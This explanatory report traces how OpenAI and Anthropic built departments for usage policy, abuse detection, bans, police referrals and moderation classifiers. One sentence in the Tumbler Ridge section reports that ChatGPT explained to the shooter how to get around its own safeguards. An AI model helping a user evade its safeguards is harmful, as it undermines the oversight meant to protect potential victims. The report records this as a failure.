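# How OpenAI and Anthropic built safeguards, security and policy departments, and what it meant for safety research

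## How two research groups became product companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies based in San Francisco that develop large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both began as research groups. As they became sellers of AI, from 2020 onwards, they set up departments that a research group doesn't need, to enforce rules on customers, investigate abuse, secure the company's systems, fight lawsuits and deal with governments. Both also employ researchers who study how the most advanced models might cause severe harm. Those researchers draw on the same budgets, hiring pools and computers as the rest of the company, so the new departments may have taken some of the resources they would otherwise have had.

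### OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever promised work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI kept this promise in full for a little over three years. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure, which let investors earn a return up to a limit, and took $1 billion from Microsoft, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Guo, Ao and colleagues (2026) for the investment firm Contrary.

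In June 2020 OpenAI opened a programming interface, or API, to its model GPT-3. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back the answer, so the customer never has a copy of the model. OpenAI began with a small private trial, reviewed what each customer proposed to build, and capped how much text a customer could process. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI explained that it had ended the waiting list only after gaining confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI's ability to police customers therefore limited how fast it could add them.

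ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and gave the public direct access to a model, with no outside developer to screen users or share the blame. By February 2026 OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). In December 2026, as the company prepared to list its shares in 2027, Brockman, who had co-signed the founding statement, sent staff a memo that made revenue the "north star", according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026).

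### Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, six months after the API opened, and 14 colleagues eventually followed. They included his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. Jack Clark, who had directed policy at OpenAI, also became a co-founder. Guo and colleagues describe a quarrel over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. Dario Amodei puts less emphasis on money in his own account. He says the group that left believed that models would keep improving with more compute (the processing capacity used to train, study and run them), but that compute alone would not give a model good values.

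Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

Anthropic did research for about a year before it let outsiders use a model. In April 2022 it gave a few partners, such as the software company Notion, early access to Claude. It released Claude in Britain and the United States in March 2023, at first through an API with limited access, and opened a public website that July. Anthropic entered the market almost three years after OpenAI, and some of its founders had watched OpenAI's first API go on sale.

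On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An S-1 is the filing a company must make before selling shares to the public. Anthropic made the filing public on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, less than six months after the announcement.

### How many people

Staff totals for the two companies come from scattered disclosures and press reports, which vary a good deal in quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses the same sources for its company database.

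The earliest staff figure comes from an undated OpenAI mission page, probably from 2017, on which the company gave its full-time staff as 60 "researchers and engineers". The figures for 2023 come from The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an undated newsletter by the journalist Akash Pasricha that fits the end of that year. Pasricha had gathered them while reporting on Anthropic's management and named no source. Anthropic's later totals are the most reliable of the set because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took them from the company's registration filing, though EconoTimes is a minor outlet. OpenAI's total for 2026 is the least reliable. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) carried a Reuters account of a Financial Times story that relied on two unnamed people, and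 Reuters could not confirm it.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2017 | 60 | not yet founded | OpenAI |
| Early 2023 | 375 (February) | 85 (start of year) | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | no figure | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | no figure | Republic World |
| 30 September 2026 | no figure | about 5,300 | EconoTimes |

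Some other counts differ from these. Guo and colleagues report that Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, a 471% increase since 2022. That implies roughly 190 people in 2022, more than twice the 85 that The Information reported for the start of 2023. These discrepancies do not change the overall trend. OpenAI grew twelvefold in three years, while Anthropic, which had been less than a quarter of OpenAI's size, grew about sixtyfold in under four years and caught up.

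The staff totals do not separate researchers from lawyers, investigators or lobbyists. The only hint about where new hires would work comes from OpenAI, which planned to reach 8,000 staff by the end of 2026 and to add most of them in areas such as product development, research and sales.

### What selling access requires

When a research group starts selling access to a model, it takes on customers who, unlike the readers of its papers, stay connected to it for as long as it sells them access. That ongoing connection creates four kinds of work.

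A company that sells access to an AI model has to write rules for its customers and enforce them, work that internet companies call trust and safety. The developer's published rules on what customers may and may not do with a model are its usage policy. This policy is one part of the company's safeguards, which include all the rules, detection systems and staff that stop customers from using a deployed model to do harm. The developer can police customers who use the API because every request passes through its computers, where staff can inspect it and cut the customer off.

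OpenAI found that it had partly prepared for the wrong kind of abuse. It had worried most about influence operations, in which organised groups spread misleading political text, so it had limited the length of GPT-3's answers. In a trial that allowed longer answers, customers broke the rules about as often. By March 2022 OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of would-be abusers, including some who were advertising dubious medical products and others who were role-playing racist fantasies with the model.

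According to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were violating its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a customer sends a model an enormous number of queries to train another model on the answers. If they are right, the percentage is a poor guide to how many customers tried to hurt anyone, because one distiller could easily outspend thousands of spammers.

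Selling access to a model also gives a company a secret to guard. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. A group that gives its models away has no such secret, and OpenAI's founders had wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". API customers pay because the weights stay on the company's machines. Guarding the weights also matters for safety, because a thief can run a stolen model without any of the developer's safeguards. Distillation copies much of what a model can do without touching the weights, so the people who monitor customer accounts also help guard the model.

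Companies can also face legal claims from writers and publishers over the text used for training, from users over what a chatbot told them, and from business customers over their contracts. Fried noted that Anthropic had nearly 2,000 customers paying it at least $1 million a year when it filed its S-1. Contracts of that size need lawyers on both sides. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, sued the company in February 2024, alleging that it had put profit ahead of the public good, and dropped that first suit in June. When a company lists its shares, investors can also sue under securities law over misleading statements in the filing.

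Governments also want answers from the companies. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI development, and legislators began questioning the companies directly. A company's government affairs department, which includes its lobbyists, deals with legislators, regulators and officials. A government may write the rules for AI, buy it, and control a permission the company needs. For example, OpenAI names governments among those building on its platform, and Anthropic could not sell any shares until its registration with the SEC took effect.

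Google and Microsoft had departments for this work before they sold any language model. Google had moderated YouTube since the 2000s, and Microsoft had fought the US government in court over antitrust in the 1990s. Both could give the new work to existing security, legal and lobbying staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to hire people to do it.

### Frontier safety research and safety frameworks

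Frontier safety research aims to prevent severe harm from the most advanced models. It has three main branches. Alignment research tries to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it works. Dangerous capability testing checks whether a model can do things such as hack or help someone make a biological weapon. In February 2026 Anthropic had teams for Alignment and Interpretability, a Frontier Red Team for dangerous capabilities, and a Societal Impacts team, which studied AI's wider effects on society.

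Alignment researchers differ from safeguards staff mostly in where they expect danger to come from. Safeguards staff worry that the model will do what a malicious customer, such as a fraudster, asks, while alignment researchers worry that the model itself might do harm even when the customer is honest.

In practice, product safeguards and safety research overlap. OpenAI built classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to catch content that broke its rules, such as hate speech and the encouragement of self-harm. It then used the same classifiers to clean the training data for later models, so an enforcement tool also shaped the models themselves. Safety research has also led to products. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow the user's intentions, grew out of work on long-term alignment, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. OpenAI took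 this as evidence that safety research can pay for itself. It had an obvious interest in thinking so, but it also conceded that safety would sometimes conflict with immediate profit, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align.

The overlap makes safety staff hard to count. A company that hires a hundred people to review suspicious accounts can truthfully report a larger safety staff while the number of people working on alignment stays flat. A researcher who spends a year on a classifier against biological weapons could be counted in either group.

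The formal link between the two kinds of work is the safety framework, a developer's published commitments on which protections a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both work in roughly the same way. The company names the capabilities that could lead to severe harm and describes a threshold for each, and researchers test new models against those thresholds. The company commits to having particular protections, chiefly safeguards against misuse and security for the weights, in place before it releases a model that crosses a threshold.

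A test result from a research team can create months of work for the safeguards and security departments. Anthropic calls its tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels, and it first applied Level 3 in May 2025, to a model in the Claude 4 family. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests itself and can revise its safety framework, so only the company itself or a law can hold it to that framework.

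### The policy researchers who came first

Both companies employed policy researchers early to anticipate harm, so they did not build everything from scratch. Two of Anthropic's founders had held senior policy posts at OpenAI. OpenAI traces its work on misuse to research on the malicious use of AI in 2018 and to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in 2019. Its staff released GPT-2 in stages, holding back the largest version at first, while they and others studied how people might abuse it. They also analysed how competition might lead developers to neglect safety precautions, and worked with outside experts to demonstrate how a language model could serve an influence operation.

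Anthropic published a paper in the same spirit in February 2022, before Claude had any outside users. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* described how a model's overall performance improves steadily as developers make it larger, while particular skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, can appear abruptly. A developer therefore cannot know beforehand everything a new model will be able to do or everything customers will try to do with it.

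The companies started with very little to draw on for tasks like closing accounts or answering subpoenas, which were unlike their early research. But that research did shape their first rules. OpenAI aimed its original guidelines and detection systems at risks that its own and outside researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content and malicious software, then revised both as real cases came in. It admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act on kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

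## Writing and enforcing rules for users

### OpenAI's application reviews, 2020 to 2022

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it decided case by case what people could build with GPT-3. Developers had to submit their planned products for approval, and OpenAI judged them against its use case guidelines. The rules were detailed. In February 2021, for example, OpenAI clarified that it did not allow tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). By that November, the guidelines listed uses that OpenAI almost always approved and others that it refused.

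Approved customers had a token quota, which capped the total amount of text they could process (a token is a word or part of a word), and a rate limit, which capped how quickly they could send requests. OpenAI meant the rate limits to curb spam and misleading content, and found that they also helped customers control their spending. It also limited the length of each answer, to keep GPT-3 from writing the kind of long misleading articles that people had written by hand in earlier influence operations.

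By March 2022, when OpenAI published its retrospective on misuse, it no longer believed in the length limit, which had barely affected violations in its pilot study. OpenAI suspected that short posts were the greater risk, because they can make a misleading story look popular. The ban on tweet generators addressed short posts, but the length limit did not.

OpenAI also admitted that it had failed to foresee some of the misuse it found and had expected other kinds to be rare. It could count only the hundreds of abusers it caught, and it gave no breakdown by type of abuse. The retrospective is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's predictions were inaccurate, but it gives little indication of how common each kind of abuse was.

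OpenAI dropped its application reviews in autumn 2022. From 25 October, developers could launch a product without waiting for approval, provided they followed the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped asking them to register their products and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. It released ChatGPT later that month.

In the changelog, OpenAI said only that it had moved to an "outcomes-based approach", but the retrospective suggests why the old approach no longer worked well. A reviewer who reads a product plan learns only what the developer claims to intend, and a spammer can submit a respectable plan. Reviews also took staff time for every new product, including harmless ones. ChatGPT would have made the system unworkable anyway, because its users have no product plan to submit. With monitoring, however, staff usually learn of a violation only after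 it has happened.

Prior approval has since returned for a few sensitive uses. Intermediaries now need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models, as does anyone who wants to use the models for national security or law enforcement. Anthropic runs programmes in which cybersecurity professionals and life scientists can apply for looser restrictions.

### Who writes and tests the rules

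Anthropic's Safeguards team writes and enforces the company's usage policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. When they draft a rule, they consider how likely a misuse is, how many people it could affect, and whether the harm would be physical, psychological, economic, societal or a loss of individual autonomy. Anthropic uses these five types of harm to guide discussion and does not compute a score from them.

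The team then tests its rules with outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health, which Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing. The specialists identify their concerns, and the testers give the model difficult prompts and compare its answers with the policy. Before the 2024 American election, for example, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner to the product that sent people with election questions to an authoritative source, but did not change the rule.

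New products can also require new ways of enforcing existing rules. Before Anthropic released a tool that let Claude operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help spammers create and distribute spam. Anthropic's rules already banned spam, so the team built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

Anthropic revises the policy about once a year, partly in response to abuse it has seen. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so Anthropic gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns. The section also covers a newer tactic, in which a company sets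 up several websites that look independent and has them all repeat the same claim so that search engines and chatbots will treat it as well supported. Rijo (2026) highlighted the ban on this tactic for an audience of marketers in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

Customer complaints can also loosen the rules. Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign material, on the grounds that nobody knew how AI-written content would affect democracy. Users objected that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and ordinary political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deception, election disruption and voter targeting. Rijo reports that in November 2026 Anthropic also lifted its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

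### The two policies today

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. Both companies forbid uses such as weapons development, fraud, hacking and the sexual exploitation of children. Their rules differ more on politics, sex and police work.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaigns | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Allows campaigning, but bans deception such as faked endorsements |
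| Sexual content | Bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything sexual involving minors | Bans all explicit content, including erotic chat |
| Police work | Allows it after review and approval | Bans use in decisions to investigate, arrest or sentence people |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was involved |
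| Training other models | Bans it for models meant to replace OpenAI's own | Bans it for any AI model without permission |

OpenAI's policy is much shorter than Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI has spent several years merging its rules. It combined its separate policies on use cases and content in February 2023. It added guidance for particular services in January 2024, then returned to a single set of rules for all its products in October 2025.

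Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains far more detail on the use of AI in decisions about people. It lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and immigration. A recommendation in one of these areas needs a reviewer with relevant training or experience and the authority to change it. The policy makes exceptions for favorable decisions. For example, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full without human review where the law permits, but a qualified person must review a refusal or a reduced payment. Anthropic removed journalism from the high-risk list in the November revision.

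The same revision covers vehicles, factory equipment and other machines that Claude controls, when they could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any moment, and the machine must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed or force must be built into the equipment or a separate controller, so they still apply if the model makes a mistake.

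OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on professional advice have been growing more similar. The American law firm Baker Donelson noted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's 2025 rules on fields such as law, health care and insurance resembled those Anthropic had announced that August. The firm also pointed to new laws in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from lawyers at both companies reading the same laws.

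In its November revision, OpenAI spelled out what its existing ban on distillation covers. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training data for a competing model, to score or rank that model's answers for training, or to choose that model's training examples. OpenAI argues that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a fair safety argument, and it also serves a company's commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its product.

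A new Anthropic rule bans customers from being persistently cruel to the company's models (Shanklin, 2026, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*). OpenAI has no equivalent rule.

Both companies can make exceptions to their rules. OpenAI grants them to particular partners, and Anthropic can write different limits into government contracts if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic has refused some government requests for exceptions. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it would not lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

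### From a flagged conversation to a ban

A review usually starts when automated systems flag a conversation or an account. Reports from users can also start one, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens next at OpenAI. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study, or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may close the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones.

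At Anthropic, software often acts before any person does. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam, it can trigger extra instructions to Claude mid-conversation, and in a narrow set of cases the system stops the answer. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer doesn't necessarily mean they broke a rule. For suspected violations, it can warn the user or slow down, restrict, suspend or permanently close the account.

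The number of accounts Anthropic bans has grown about tenfold since late 2024. The company reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half (January 2026 edition). The total for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million (July 2026 edition), or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees, so software must be making most of the decisions.

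Most of these bans may have involved nothing dangerous. Anthropic also closes accounts for breaches of its terms of service and for sign-ups from countries it doesn't serve, and one spammer can open thousands of accounts. The totals are therefore a better measure of how much account traffic Anthropic has to police than of how many people tried to do harm.

Banned users can appeal to the Safeguards team by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. Anthropic received 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of those appealed. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or nearly 11%. Either its systems had begun to ban more innocent people or its reviewers had become more willing to admit mistakes. The overall error rate is unknown, because appeals came to less than 4% of bans in both periods, and spammers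 with many spare accounts have no reason to appeal.

### Where OpenAI put its enforcement staff

OpenAI's job advertisements show that the people who enforced its rules worked on the commercial side of the company. One advertisement, for a policy enforcement specialist, probably dates from 2022, since the newest product it mentions is the image generator DALL-E 2, released that April. In it, OpenAI described trust and safety as a "small, focused team" within Applied AI, the group responsible for turning the company's research into products. The specialist would judge difficult content and help automate moderation.

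Trust and safety work at OpenAI could be hectic. The Integrity Institute, an association of trust and safety workers, interviewed Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, and the safety researcher Todor Markov for its podcast. In *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, the institute's director, Sahar Massachi, described a job that ranged from large questions about AI to stopping DALL-E from drawing penises on its launch day.

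By 2026 OpenAI was running trust and safety operations from its customer support organisation, whereas early trust and safety staff had worked alongside the people who built the products. OpenAI advertised a post in Dublin, *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, that required at least five years' experience. The analyst would handle appeals and urgent cases, investigate new kinds of abuse, and work with outside vendors to build content moderation procedures.

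The move makes sense for a company with millions of business customers, many of whom will eventually ask why a request was blocked. It also gives the same person two jobs that can conflict, since the Dublin analyst was to act against bad actors and work with sales account teams to resolve customers' policy problems. The advertisement covers only operations staff, so the people who write OpenAI's policies may well work elsewhere. Still, neither post was in a research group.

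### Money from customers who break the rules

Banning a paying customer costs the company money. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms. Fried put the company's revenue at $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which is roughly $35 billion for about 5,300 employees. The rule-breakers therefore probably paid Anthropic between $1 billion and $2.5 billion in those nine months.

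Perfect enforcement would have cost Anthropic less than that sum, because it would have saved the cost of running its models for these customers, and some of them would have changed their behaviour to keep their access. But even half of that sum would be a lot for a company preparing to sell shares to give up, and investors could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had tried to find the violators quickly.

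The answer depends a good deal on who the violators were. Fried mentions outside experts who believe much of the money came from distillation. If they are right, Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to cut those customers off, because a competitor that buys millions of answers to train its own model pays once and may then take away Anthropic's other customers. Stricter enforcement would then reduce this year's revenue but protect future revenue.

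Anthropic has less incentive to act when a customer breaks a rule that protects somebody else. Suppose a large company uses Claude to screen job applicants and never tells them. The company pays well and doesn't threaten Anthropic's business, and the applicants don't know they have anything to complain about. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the same nine months, so suspending even one of them would noticeably reduce that revenue. The published percentage does not separate this kind of violation from distillation, or from honest work done in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell.

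### When to tell the police

Most enforcement involves only the company and the user. The main exception by volume is child sexual abuse material, which both companies report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such cases. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Most of Anthropic's came from matching uploaded images against databases of known material, which takes little judgment. Threats of violence are much harder to judge, because a novelist, an angry teenager and someone who will go on to kill may type similar things.

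Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes OpenAI's earlier rule, which let human reviewers report a user to the police if they decided that the person posed an imminent threat to others. That threshold became the subject of a public dispute after an 18-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that investigators found the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT.

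British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over these chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that OpenAI had flagged them before the attack but did not warn the police. It also alleges that the company failed to deliver the safety reforms it promised afterwards, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised in public (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). No court has ruled on these claims. If the first is true, OpenAI's detection worked, and the failure was in how its staff decided to respond.

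An American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot had explained how to get around its safeguards. This was separate evidence that ChatGPT's own restrictions had failed, and the Canadian government said it raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

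The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (paNOW, 2026).

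On 28 April, eleven weeks after the shooting, OpenAI set out its current policy of notifying the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its reviewers may refer a user to the police even if the user has never mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, and they can consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. This flexible test will catch more people who keep the details of their plans to themselves than a stricter one would, but it will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

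On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, citing two news stories, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

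In the other case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in detention before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the replies are needed to judge the case fairly because they would show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or had been playing along with a story.

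OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 will get less practical information about weapons. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this change. OpenAI promised a public report on violence and other community safety issues every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans, or how often its age estimates are wrong.

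## Detecting and investigating abuse

Reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic can read only a tiny fraction of what customers type, so both companies have to choose which conversations to send them. They do this in stages, starting with software cheap enough to run on nearly every conversation and ending with investigators who may spend weeks on one group of accounts. The companies' published descriptions are incomplete but fit a common pattern.

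### How a conversation becomes a case

Software does the first check for abuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the company's tools. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as particular words.

A detector that uses little enough compute to run on everything will raise many false alarms, so a stronger model can reread what it flags. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and monitors those customers itself. According to its *Abuse monitoring*, a language model checks the flagged prompts and answers to confirm the first result, and Microsoft employees take over when the automated review is unavailable or not confident enough. OpenAI's own arrangements may differ, though the reasoning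 models on its list would suit this job.

In OpenAI's child-safety work, human reviewers read a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. This limits how many private conversations staff see, but it also means that reviewers cannot catch what the classifier misses.

Staff also look for links between accounts, because some abuse can't be seen in any single conversation. An Anthropic system that groups similar conversations once found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke a rule, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper about the system, describes the case.

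API customers present the opposite problem, since one account may send requests from thousands of people using the customer's app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, usually a scrambled version of the person's username or email address. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one user without learning who it is, and the developer is less likely to lose service because of that person.

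Threat intelligence teams investigate organised or skilled abusers, such as state hackers, across many accounts. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic says its team works out what an abuser was doing, identifies who was responsible if the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. The team then uses its findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares some of the findings with governments and other companies.

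Few banned accounts can get this much attention. Anthropic drew lessons for its classifiers from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a tiny share of all the accounts it closed in that period.

### A worked example of two filters

An example with invented numbers shows the value of a second filter. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 breaks its rules. Its first detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent conversations. A second filter rereads everything flagged and keeps 90% of the real violations and 0.5% of the false flags. Each reviewer can judge 100 cases a day.

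| Stage | Violations | Innocent conversations | Total | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| After the first detector | 950 | 99,990 | about 100,900 | about 1,010 |
| After the second filter | 855 | about 500 | about 1,355 | 14 |

Innocent conversations outnumber violations so heavily that fewer than 1 in 100 of the first detector's flags are correct, even though the detector sounds accurate. After the second filter, about 63% of the remaining cases are real violations, but the filter also discards 95 violations a day, on top of the 50 that the first detector missed.

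The calculation assumes that the filters err independently, so the second filter is no more likely to misjudge a conversation that the first misjudged than any other. In practice, two filters may share training data or fail on the same kinds of conversation. If the second filter kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 0.5%, the company would have nearly 21,000 cases a day and need 209 reviewers.

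A second model might catch some of the mistakes Anthropic's classifiers make and repeat others. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers with ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, on a sample of real conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of "unconstrained" role-play. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison would not have revealed any mistakes that Claude shared with the classifiers.

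### OpenAI's moderation classifier of 2022

The example's rate of 1 in 10,000 is a little lower than the rates OpenAI measured for some of the rarer kinds of harmful text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. It also explains how OpenAI built the classifier it used to find such text.

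The classifier had five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also scored three severe forms separately, namely sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI started from a small GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, each giving a probability for one category. The definitions excluded sex education and hate speech quoted for commentary.

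These eight categories resemble those of a social network's moderation system. OpenAI was already worried about fraud, malicious software and political deception, but none of the categories covers them. For example, a polite email asking someone to confirm their bank details could go unflagged.

People had to label examples before the classifier could learn from them. OpenAI met regularly with its annotators to discuss borderline cases, and rewrote its instructions when the annotators disagreed with its own auditors. Overall agreement with the auditors was a poor measure of the annotators' work, because almost all text is harmless and an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree nearly every time. In each category, the auditors therefore checked ten passages that annotators had labelled as undesired, which exposed those labelled wrongly. They also checked ten that the model had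 rated as more likely than not to be undesired, which helped show what annotators had missed.

OpenAI also used the classifier to look for bad labels. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the passages where the model's score disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, OpenAI had all the disputed passages labelled again.

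To find more examples of the rarest categories, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose what people label next. It combined random passages with passages that the model scored highly and others whose scores were least certain. In a three-round experiment, the researchers scored 500,000 passages from customers per round and picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the passages chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For threatening hate, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, which is still only about 13 passages in 2,000.

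OpenAI had GPT-3 write examples to fill the gaps. An early version of the classifier had also rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so OpenAI used artificial examples to correct the bias. Staff took templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with both groups of people and objects like "black blanket", so the classifier would learn that neither a group's name nor a negative word was hateful on its own.

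Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of undesired content that the classifier catches. This area summarises precision across all levels of recall, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The team compared its model with Perspective API, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit.

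| Category | OpenAI | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | no such category |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.39 |

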